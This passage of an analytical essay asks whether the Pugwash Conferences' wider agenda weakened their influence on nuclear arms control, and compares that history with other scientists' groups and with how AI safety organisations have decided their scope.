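Feld was complaining about symposia, which had one subject each, so a crowded conference agenda could not have been the direct cause. Two symposia worried him. One was the Czechoslovak meeting on the role of scientists, which he wanted to support for political reasons. The other was a Finnish symposium on a security commission for Europe, a subject Pugwash had discussed for years. The Finns were basing it on a paper that the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung had given at Nice in 1968, and there were "serious doubts" about how it would go. The Executive Committee asked the Polish group to postpone its arms control symposium so that members of the European security study group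 would put some effort into preparing the Finnish one.

Pugwash was therefore short of people with time to prepare, and the two meetings that needed the same people were both about arms and security. The list of 1969 symposia that Feld sent out that month included none on development, and energy was its only newer subject. Adding subjects could have made the shortage worse, but Feld did not say that it had. In November he reported that the Americans who had been at Sochi thought it one of "the most productive and interesting conferences of recent years". He was asking his readers for money in the same letter, which may have made his report more favorable.

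Kaplan came closer to the dilution argument, since he contrasted the annual conferences with the narrower symposia and workshops. But the Executive Committee kept all the subjects and decided instead that the 1979 conference in Mexico City need not cover every item on its agenda. The conference would discuss a topic only if the right experts were coming and someone had sent in an adequate paper, whether the topic was development or missiles.

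A narrow subject did not guarantee focus, either. In December 1978, just before the Executive Committee met, Pugwash held its Geneva workshop on crises that might lead to nuclear war. The 27 participants included Graham Allison and Alexander George, two leading American scholars of how governments make decisions. Parts of their report are specific, such as the explanation that a leader under extreme stress considers fewer options, misapplies the lessons of past crises and thinks less about long-term consequences. But the report begins with the seventy million years that mammals have been on earth, and mentions population growth, urbanisation and environmental damage before it reaches nuclear war. The "long-winded platitudes" Kaplan complained of may have owed as much to how Pugwash drafted its documents as to the length of its agenda.

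Barnaby thought most international institutions serve their original purpose well for 10 to 15 years and then linger on, with the more successful ones lingering longest. He blamed Pugwash's decline on a shortage of young scientists, which he attributed partly to the network's elitism. He did not blame the decline on development, which he mentioned only as something Pugwash had "recently" added, although it had done so about 20 years earlier.

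His theory implies that Pugwash would have started to decline between 1967 and 1972 whatever it discussed. The theory is hard to test, because an institution that survives might be either lingering or doing well. Kraft and Sachse draw almost the opposite conclusion from Pugwash's long life, suggesting that it could be treated as a barometer of the organization's usefulness. Barnaby also judged Pugwash by whether it had achieved complete nuclear disarmament, a standard no private network could have met.

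The Nobel committee did not say that the wider agenda had cost Pugwash influence. Its citation shows which work it admired most, but it could have admired the nuclear work just as much if Pugwash had never discussed anything else. The citation also left out chemical and biological weapons (CBW), where Pugwash had done some of its most sustained work. Perry Robinson had spent 30 years on that subject, but he thought the citation "rightly emphasized" nuclear weapons.

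### Why American specialists wanted a smaller group

The Americans moved to a narrower forum for reasons other than Pugwash's new subjects, and most of those reasons predated its work on development. If the new subjects had caused the move, it would be the best evidence that the wider agenda weakened Pugwash's influence.

Participants never really set aside their governments' positions. According to Kraft and Sachse, posturing along national and bloc lines was a constant feature of the meetings, especially during crises. Western leaders of Pugwash worried about Soviet manipulation, while critics at home called them naive or worse. An American who had come to discuss how many missiles each side needed could easily lose patience with speeches that sounded like propaganda.

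The Moscow conference of late 1960 brought in more people of this kind. Afterwards, officials in Washington and London began to see the conferences as useful, and scientific advisers and defence intellectuals started to attend. Kraft and Sachse name Kissinger, Wiesner and Walt Rostow among the Americans, and Solly Zuckerman and John Cockcroft among the British. Pugwash was therefore gaining access to Western governments just as some of its best-connected participants had reason to want a different kind of meeting.

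They met next at Stowe, Vermont, in September 1961, soon after the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing. Rotblat later recalled that this "cast a deep shadow over the gathering". Several Americans reportedly refused to sign the statement from Stowe, but none of the works cited here gives their names or reasons. They might have thought the text too easy on the Soviet Union or wanted to protect their positions as government advisers. They were almost certainly not objecting to development, which Pugwash did not take up seriously until 1964.

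Pugwash had already widened its agenda a little by then, with the 1959 conference on chemical and biological weapons and one on scientific cooperation, held at Stowe just before the one on disarmament. Each subject had its own conference, so neither took time from the discussion of nuclear weapons.

Some prominent early members were also becoming less involved. In the early 1960s the Continuing Committee came to regard Russell, the chemist Linus Pauling and Leo Szilard as troublesome, each for different reasons. The American specialists soon had something much like the small political meetings Szilard had wanted in 1957.

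Kraft and Sachse trace the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group back to Pugwash. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side, and Mikhail Millionshchikov led the Soviet one. In the group, scientists from the two countries that had most of the missiles could talk without colleagues from 20 other countries listening and without having to agree on a public statement. Some American and Soviet scientists had begun private talks by September 1964, as Perry Robinson noted, more than a year before the Addis Ababa conference on development.

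This order of events makes it very unlikely that adding development to the agenda drove the specialists out, though it could still have made them less willing to return. The agenda may also have widened because the most detailed talks about missiles had moved elsewhere, leaving Pugwash with more room for other subjects and more need of them. No one in Feld's memoranda describes widening the agenda for this reason, but the dates fit this explanation at least as well as they fit dilution.

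The two forums also shared members. Feld invited Doty to Sochi in 1969 and referred to the bilateral group as "Doty's Joint Study Group". In May he suggested that Doty join the working group on nuclear weapons, but by July Feld had moved him to the one on current wars. In this one case, a specialist's attention within Pugwash shifted from nuclear arms to Vietnam, Nigeria and the Middle East, not to food or pollution.

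Official negotiations gave governments another reason to rely less on private channels. After the American-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, each side could ask the other technical questions directly.

The bilateral group offers a rough comparison. It involved only two countries and dealt only with arms control, so a broad agenda could not have harmed it, yet it stopped meeting in the mid-1970s. If governments had lost interest in Pugwash mainly because of its long agenda, the narrower group would probably have lasted longer. But Millionshchikov's death in 1973 may have contributed to the group's end, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

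### What historians credit to Pugwash

If the wider agenda reduced Pugwash's influence over nuclear policy, its role in nuclear agreements should have shrunk as it added subjects. Historians have studied four agreements closely enough for a rough check.

Kraft and Sachse summarise much of this work. In a 1996 study of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, Bernd Kubbig called Pugwash scientists "icebreakers". Kai-Henrik Barth wrote in 2006 that the conferences had produced new ideas that shaped foreign policy, above all on the partial test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is the fullest study of Pugwash in the Soviet Union. Kraft and colleagues single out his account of how Pugwash helped prepare the ABM Treaty and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

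The most recent overall assessment is by the historian Paul Rubinson. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported the Urban Institute's work on the history of philanthropy, which produced a review of Pugwash's social impact (Karnofsky, 2019, *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*). According to an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, Rubinson found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash had a key role in making the partial test ban and the ABM Treaty possible.

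| Agreement | Historians who credit Pugwash with a part | Subjects Pugwash had added by then |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Barth, Rubinson | CBW, scientific cooperation |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Barth | CBW, scientific cooperation, development |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Kubbig, Evangelista, Rubinson | CBW, scientific cooperation, development, energy, environment |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Evangelista | The same as in 1972 |

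Governments concluded three of the four agreements after Pugwash had taken up development. That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the dilution claim, in which the new subjects destroyed Pugwash's influence over nuclear weapons. A weaker version fits better, because the table shows a 15-year gap between agreements after 1972. The superpowers negotiated the second SALT agreement, signed in 1979, during that gap. The gap includes the years when only two of Pugwash's 18 workshops and symposia were on nuclear topics, but it also includes most of the SALT negotiations, so we cannot tell from it which mattered more.

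The ABM Treaty is the most useful case, because Pugwash was discussing missile defence while its agenda was growing. In the statement that Feld sent to former participants after Sochi, the Continuing Committee explained why such defences were dangerous. Neither side could know how well they would work, so each would assume that the other's weapons worked as well as possible and its own as badly as possible, and would build more missiles to be safe. Missiles carrying several separately targeted warheads would have the same effect. The working group wanted both subjects at the top of the SALT agenda.

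Preparations for the nuclear discussions at Sochi were serious, even though the conference also had a development group. Kistiakowsky, Rathjens and Wiesner had offered to write a paper on the agreements that SALT might consider. But the governments did only half of what the nuclear working group wanted, limiting missile defences in 1972 and leaving multiple warheads unrestricted.

Evangelista uses what he calls the "paradox of state strength" to explain how such ideas could reach Soviet leaders. Western scientists could criticise their governments freely but often struggled to get a hearing. Soviet scientists had much less freedom, but the senior ones had direct access to decision-makers. An American who convinced a few Soviet academicians that missile defence was a mistake might therefore have more effect in Moscow than in Washington. This kind of influence required the right Soviet participants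 and enough private time with them, and a separate working group on a subject such as protein deficiency would not have prevented it.

It is harder to say which forum deserves the credit, because Kubbig studied Pugwash and the bilateral group together, and men such as Doty and Millionshchikov belonged to both. Millionshchikov recorded that he had changed his mind about missile defence at a Pugwash meeting, but he would have had many chances to discuss it in the bilateral group before he said so publicly. Pugwash has a stronger claim to have first brought these people together than to have produced the treaty.

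### How good is the evidence?

Evangelista worked in Russian archives and interviewed both activists and officials, so his findings carry more weight than participants' memories alone. EA Forum contributors quote Rubinson as calling Evangelista's book "the most groundbreaking work on Pugwash". Rubinson's favourable verdict therefore probably rests partly on Evangelista's research and is not fully independent of it.

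Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists the privacy of the conferences and the network's complicated structure among the obstacles to research. Kraft and Sachse add that the Continuing Committee's minutes often contain little more than an agenda, that its members preferred to settle sensitive matters in person or by telephone, and that many government files on nuclear weapons remain closed. They distinguish between influencing a policy directly and influencing the climate of opinion in which governments make it. In 2018 Kraft and colleagues thought Pugwash had arguably influenced the climate of opinion and might have influenced policy directly. Two years later Kraft and Sachse called both kinds of influence difficult to prove, and proposed studying what Pugwash meant to its participants instead.

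The choice of cases is also a problem. A reader of *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the EA Forum, warned its author against picking an example because it had succeeded, though the reader thought the study might still explain how private talks work. The same warning applies to most of this literature, since historians tend to write about the treaties that governments signed. Advice that governments ignored would be a fairer test of influence. At Sochi, for instance, the nuclear group agreed that the difficulty of detecting underground tests was no longer a serious obstacle to banning them, but governments did not conclude a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996.

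Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, are more restrained than Barth or Rubinson, describing Pugwash's impact on world politics as "modest". If they are right, Pugwash had less influence to lose than either side of the debate over its wider agenda tends to assume.

### Nuclear forces in Europe in the 1980s

In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe in response to Soviet ones, and offered to negotiate over both. Pugwash began its series of nuclear workshops in Geneva the next month and largely set its newer subjects aside.

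The official talks on these missiles also took place in Geneva. They began in November 1981, broke down two years later when the Soviet delegation walked out, and resumed in March 1985 as part of wider negotiations. Between August 1982 and June 1987 Pugwash held a nuclear meeting about every five months on average, so it almost certainly held some while the official delegations were not meeting and private talks should have been especially useful. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which required them to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

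It is much less clear whether officials used the workshops. The shared location would have made it easy for negotiators to attend or talk to participants over dinner, but it does not prove that they did. Robert McNamara's attendance at meetings from 1982 onward is good evidence that Pugwash could still attract people with experience at the highest level, although he had left the Pentagon 14 years earlier.

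Politicians' praise is also indirect evidence of influence. Kraft and Sachse cite an April 1984 letter from Helmut Schmidt as one of several testimonies to the usefulness of Pugwash's work. Schmidt knew the subject well, having been West German chancellor when NATO made its 1979 decision. But he had lost office in 1982, and a letter of appreciation does not show that he relied on Pugwash while in power.

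Gorbachev reportedly told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been "crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons". The EA Forum entry takes this from Rubinson's review. Only Gorbachev could have ordered the Soviet concessions that made the INF Treaty possible, so his opinion matters a great deal. But he may have been paying a compliment to an admired old campaigner, and the remark does not mention the workshops or any proposal that came out of them.

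Evangelista's account of the INF Treaty is therefore the best evidence that the work of these years had an effect. Connecting the treaty with the Geneva workshops in particular would require comparing the workshops' participant lists and papers with the delegations and their proposals. Perry Robinson showed that government negotiators attended the chemical weapons workshops in large numbers, but none of the sources cited here shows this for the nuclear workshops.

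Pugwash's wide remit had not left it without people who understood missiles. By 1980 it had spent years on food, energy and technology transfer, yet it could still organise specialist meetings on nuclear forces within weeks of a crisis and keep them going for most of a decade. But it concentrated on nuclear forces partly by neglecting development, so we do not know whether it could have done both well.

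### Attention, participants and reputation

The claim that nuclear weapons lost attention has the best support, at least for the annual conferences of the 1970s. At Sochi in 1969, one of the five working groups dealt with nuclear weapons. For Munich in 1977, the organisers planned eight groups, one of them on nuclear arms control. If participants had divided evenly among the groups, the share in the nuclear group would have fallen from a fifth to an eighth.

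The wider agenda had clearly not reduced the nuclear discussion to a handful of people. Sochi had 101 scientists and Munich, according to Kraft and Sachse, had 223 participants, so an even division among the working groups gives about 20 people in the nuclear group at Sochi and 28 at Munich. The Munich group would have been larger than the whole first Pugwash conference, though Munich was one of the bigger five-yearly meetings and a group at an ordinary conference would have been smaller. Kaplan's complaint was about the organisers' time to find experts and commission papers for eight subjects, which was probably scarcer than participants.

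The evidence that breadth drove away well-connected participants is much weaker. The bilateral group formed too early to have been a response to the wider agenda, and there is no recorded explanation for the absence of American weapons specialists from Sochi. The works cited here include no letter from anyone who declined an invitation because the agenda was too broad, though a missile expert in 1977 might reasonably have decided that a week at a conference on eight subjects was not worth the trip.

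The wider agenda does not seem to have hurt Pugwash's reputation. Western officials began to take Pugwash more seriously after 1960, when its agenda had already started to widen. Supporters nominated it unsuccessfully for the Nobel Peace Prize twice in the 1960s, and it won in 1995, after three decades of work on development. Christiansen and Simonen find its reputation surprisingly strong for an organisation of its size, resources and impact.

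The loss of attention also depended on how Pugwash added a subject. Chemical and biological weapons had their own study group, but development and the environment relied mostly on conference working groups, where each added subject needed papers, experts and rooms in the same week as the discussion of nuclear arms.

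## The same choice in other scientists' groups and in AI safety organisations

Pugwash's history cannot show how the organisation would have fared if it had kept to nuclear weapons. Other groups of scientists and doctors who opposed the arms race also had to decide how far to widen their agendas.

### Three groups that worked on the environment

Staff and students at MIT started the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a campaigning organisation, in March 1969, seven months before the Sochi conference. According to its *Our History and Accomplishments*, the founders wanted research to turn away from military technology and towards environmental and social problems. UCS's purpose was therefore broader than nuclear issues from the start.

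The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) grew large on this broad remit. Physics Today's *In profile* (2009) gives it 80,000 members and 130 staff, and EBSCO's undated *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded* puts the membership above 100,000. UCS kept working on nuclear weapons, but this seems to have become a small part of its work. By early 2017 its website listed 11 accomplishments since 2010. Eight were about climate, energy or forests, two were about the place of science in politics, and one was helping to persuade the US Senate to approve New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Its longer timeline has more nuclear entries, including protests against space weapons and teach-ins on nuclear war for 100,000 students. A list of successes is a rough guide to effort, because there were few nuclear treaties to win after 2010. UCS's spending on each subject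 would be a better guide.

Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) is a better test, because American doctors founded it in 1961 to oppose nuclear war. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Grow Complacent* (1990) reports that its membership dropped after the partial test ban of 1963 and recovered only in the late 1970s, under a new leader, Helen Caldicott. It had 55,000 members in the mid-1980s and 40,000 by October 1990.

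PSR then tried to broaden its appeal. The Los Angeles chapter co-sponsored an environmental symposium, and the chapter in neighbouring Orange County, which had shrunk from 250 members to 180, planned a conference on the environment. The San Francisco chapter, SF Bay PSR, dates the change in the national mission to about three decades after 1961. InfluenceWatch's *Physicians for Social Responsibility*, a profile by a partisan watchdog site, dates it to 1992.

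Members had started leaving before PSR widened its agenda, so taking up the environment was not what first drove them away. It does not seem to have brought them back either. PSR had 125 chapters in 1990, and the San Francisco chapter now puts the number at 24. Mergers may explain some of that fall, and PSR might have done worse if it had worked only on nuclear weapons. But it had already been through one long slump with a single subject, and it revived when people became frightened again. During that slump, it had fewer members to campaign with while governments were negotiating the treaties of the 1970s.

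The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine Rabinowitch edited, widened the scope of its Doomsday Clock much later. The clock is its best-known feature and symbolises how close the world is to catastrophe. In January 2007 the *Bulletin*'s directors moved it from seven minutes to midnight to five, citing failures to deal with nuclear weapons and the climate crisis (*Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes*, 2007). Benios (2007) notes in *Data Points, April 2007* that the directors had never before taken climate change into account. The *Bulletin* now covers nuclear risk, climate change and "disruptive technologies", including artificial intelligence (AI).

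The MacArthur Foundation's *75 Years Later, Bulletin of Atomic Scientists Continues Expanding Reach* describes a growing and younger audience. MacArthur helps fund the magazine, so it had an interest in reporting good news, and the new readers may have come for the Doomsday Clock rather than the newer subjects. A magazine can also add a subject more easily than an organisation that advises negotiators, because it can commission articles from outside experts, while the organisation has to find and keep its own.

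### A campaign with one demand

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign took the opposite course. According to Wittner's *How the Peace Movement Can Win*, Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, was irritated that American peace groups were pursuing different agendas. In 1979 she proposed that they unite behind the single demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons.

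The idea quickly grew into a mass campaign, and its single demand brought in far more people than the divided groups had. But the campaign lasted less than a decade as a separate organisation. It merged with SANE, an older disarmament group, in 1987, and was already declining by 1988, according to Colwell and Bond's *American Peace Movement Organizations* (1994).

A campaign can be short-lived without being a failure. Lieberfeld cites research by the sociologist William Gamson, who found that single-issue groups tend to be better at achieving their goals. This is only a correlation, and single-issue groups may choose easier goals. Even so, a narrow agenda might help a group achieve its goals while a broad one helps it last, and its leaders would have to decide which they need more.

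### Groups that are missing from the record

UCS, PSR and the *Bulletin* are a biased sample because they all still exist. Suppose 20 nuclear groups added the environment to their agendas in 1990 and 15 of them closed within a few years. Someone looking for examples today would find the five survivors and might conclude that widening had saved them. A study can avoid this bias by starting with a list of groups made before anyone knew which would survive.

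Colwell and Bond had such a list. They surveyed American peace groups in 1988 and received answers from 411. Four years later, as the Cold War ended, they looked for the same groups. They confirmed that 57 had closed or stopped working on peace, and they presumed that another 33 they could not reach had closed, making 22 per cent of the 411 in total. Seven more refused to take part, saying that they did not belong to the peace movement or had moved away from it.

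The count of 57 includes groups that were still operating but had moved to a different subject. A group that widens its agenda and gradually drops its original cause can therefore appear as a closure in one set of records and a success in another.

Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo used these data to study which groups survived. Colwell and Bond summarise their results:

- **National groups** seemed to survive better if they had a broad peace focus and avoided public links that damaged their legitimacy.
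- **Small local groups** tended to close because they lacked a minimum of money and organisation.

The finding about national groups is the best evidence here that breadth helps an organisation survive, but it covers only four years. A "broad peace focus" also means working on several questions of war and peace, which is more like Pugwash adding chemical weapons or regional conflicts than adding pollution.

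A broader message may also appeal to fewer people. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, by Marullo, Ron Pagnucco and Jackie Smith, compared how the surviving groups described their cause in 1988 and 1992. It found a shift from bilateral ideas such as the freeze towards broader and more radical ones. According to Colwell and Bond, the three thought this shift helped to keep committed activists, who wanted a fuller explanation of the world's problems, but was not aimed at the wider public. If so, PSR's leaders were wrong to expect that taking up the environment would bring in many new members, though it may have given existing members a reason to stay.

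### What AI safety organisations have decided

AI safety organisations try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as new biological weapons or systems that escape human control. They also have to decide what to do about bias in automated decisions, lost jobs, child safety, misinformation and pollution from data centres. Several organisations changed their scope or their message in 2025.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the MP Chi Onwurah (UK Parliament, 2025), he wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which others were dealing with. He thought the public expected this focus from such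 a body. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new team on criminal misuse.

In a written statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle said the new name reflected the priorities the institute's staff had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's original remit. The Independent reported that Rishi Sunak, prime minister when it opened in 2023, had wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, among the critics.

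The British government therefore kept the subjects that suited a security agency, not only those that posed a catastrophic risk. It dropped bias but gave crime a team of its own, even though fraud is no more a threat to humanity than bias is. It could also leave bias to other officials, whereas an independent group that drops a subject has no guarantee that anyone else will take it up.

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, narrowed its work much more. It had covered many global problems, though it had ranked AI first since 2016. It announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It thought companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030 and that the time to influence the laws and norms around it was limited. It also had too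 few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well alongside everything else. Its later review of 2023 to mid-2025 confirms that it made the change.

80,000 Hours admitted that it was "taking a bet" and that other causes would get less attention. But it distinguished between work on other causes that takes little staff time and work that takes a lot. Its job board could keep listing other jobs, with a higher bar, because adding a listing takes little time away from finding AI jobs. It expected to publish almost no new articles on other causes, because each one takes a writer away from AI. Pugwash could have used the same distinction when it added working groups to its conferences.

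The clearest example of widening concerned what campaigners should say to the public. The Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State worked together on this question. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, and tested messages on 1,063 people. The Centre for Future Generations' publication of the same title presents the same case as a way to involve the public in governing AI.

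This widens the message but not the remit, since a group can talk about jobs without hiring a labour economist. But a message test mainly measures what raises people's concern, and cannot show whether someone who joins because of jobs will later support limits on the most dangerous systems. Pugwash's records leave a similar question open about the scientists who first came for development.

### Does one worry about AI crowd out another?

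Critics of AI safety organisations often say that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this argument in Scientific American in 2023. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people:

| Study | Date | Participants |
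|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was and how large its impact would be.

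Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The exception was the second study, where readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third study found no drop. Participants in every group still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones.

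The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which reading about one danger makes people care less about another. But they measured opinions in a survey, and each person read only one set of headlines. An AI safety organisation considering a wider agenda also needs to know the reverse, whether talk about jobs or bias reduces concern about catastrophe. A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the study, noticed this gap. Hoes and Gilardi had a group read only about immediate risks and have published their data, so someone could check.

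Opinion is only part of the problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are scarcer than public concern. A reader can worry about two dangers at once, but an official who spends a month drafting rules on deepfakes cannot spend that month on biological weapons.

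The evidence on institutions is mostly argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and examines whether each one follows. For instance, AI investment may have risen alongside talk of existential risk, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once accepted the distraction argument, has said he was wrong. He thinks AI safety and AI ethics groups have helped each other since the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, even though they were unwilling to work together.

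The blogger who says he changed his mind thinks the harm went in the opposite direction, and that the association with "ethics" has turned the US administration and many in Congress against the word "safety". Neither source gives figures for bills, grants or staff. Both could be right if the groups helped each other under one administration and harmed each other under the next.

### Which kind of widening would it be?

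Pugwash added other weapons of mass destruction, supposed causes of war, and other global dangers to its agenda. Some issues related to AI safety fit these categories better than others.

| Issue | Closest Pugwash subject | Link with severe AI risk | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Chemical and biological weapons | Same companies and models, similar tests of safeguards | Grave harm to individuals, but no threat to whole populations |
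| Misinformation | Development, as a cause of war | Could make it harder for a country to respond to a crisis | AI produces it directly, while the bomb did not cause poverty |
| Jobs | Development, as a cause of war | Could cause unrest or weaken workers' political power | Also a very large effect of advanced AI in its own right |
| Data-centre pollution | Energy and the environment | Same companies and buildings | Local residents and planners can act without settling any question about AI |
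| Bias | None | Same models, and some of the same testing methods | An injustice in the present, with or without any later danger |

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), a position paper, outlines a case for treating some of these as causes of greater danger. It suggests plausible ways in which today's systems could affect existential risks from other sources, but it does not measure how much each one matters. The Sochi development group's claim about poverty and war had the same weakness.

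The biggest difference between Pugwash and AI safety organisations favours a wider agenda for the latter. Pugwash's subjects had little in common except the scientists who discussed them. A missile treaty did nothing for a farmer without fertiliser, and a warhead expert could not advise her. Many AI issues, however, come from the same companies, and sometimes from the same model. A law requiring companies to let outsiders test their models, or to report serious incidents, could help with child safety, fraud and biological weapons at once, though it would do much less about jobs or a data centre's water supply.

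### Where the comparison with Pugwash breaks down

Pugwash is most useful as an example of how a network gets through years when few people care about its main subject. AI safety organisations don't face that problem now, because AI is prominent. A lull is still hypothetical for them, perhaps following a long stall in AI progress or a treaty that reassured people. They might also have less time than Pugwash's chemical weapons group, which worked for nearly two decades before governments agreed on a treaty. If 80,000 Hours is right that AGI might arrive by 2030, an organisation has less reason to give up work now to survive into the 2040s.

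A lull would also hurt many AI safety organisations faster than it hurt Pugwash, which cost little to run. They pay salaries and depend on a few donors, so losing one donor could close them within months. A second source of income is therefore more attractive to them, but grants for a new subject would usually fund specific projects and might not pay for the staff who work on the old one. A donor who gave because of catastrophic risk might also object to the wider agenda.

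Pugwash could also justify an easy subject as a way to protect its channel between East and West. That justification applies less to most AI safety organisations, which deal mainly with governments and companies in their own part of the world. Private talks between American and Chinese researchers are the obvious exception. A session on medical uses of AI might help keep those talks going, as water and nutrition helped to do at Pugwash.

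But bias and misinformation divide political parties, especially in the United States, so they are not easy subjects in this sense. A group that takes them up may lose the trust of officials it needs. This danger is less like anything that followed from Pugwash's discussions of protein than like the one it faced with Cyrus Eaton, whose opinions made Western governments suspicious.

### The best arguments on each side

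An AI safety organisation can make a good case for widening its agenda without mentioning lulls. Far more people care about their jobs and their children than about extinction, and some of the rules they want would create inspectors, reporting systems and legal powers that would be needed later if a severe danger arose. Regulators who learn to test models for child safety now would be better prepared to test for more severe dangers.

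The reply is that an organisation can support a child safety bill without becoming a child safety organisation. It can lend an expert for a week and leave the rest to groups that know the subject. Its new supporters might also be satisfied too easily. A retraining scheme might satisfy someone who joined because they worried about jobs, but it would do nothing about a system that escaped human control. The commenter on the blog post feared that people who think the real problem is short-term will draw money and talent away from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

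Supporters of a narrow agenda can point to the shortage of people who understand advanced AI. 80,000 Hours gave much the same reason for its decision, and Pugwash's study group on chemical and biological weapons had benefited from keeping to one subject. A narrow group can also tell officials more easily what it wants, as the freeze campaign did.

A group that commits entirely to one forecast may lose credibility if the forecast is wrong. 80,000 Hours has kept some flexibility by asking how much a piece of work would help AI go better, rather than how closely it relates to AI, so it can still work on biological risks that AI makes worse. It also intends to look for signs that its plan is failing, and it has kept its older articles online. Those articles could make it easier to return to other causes, though it would still have to find people to update them.
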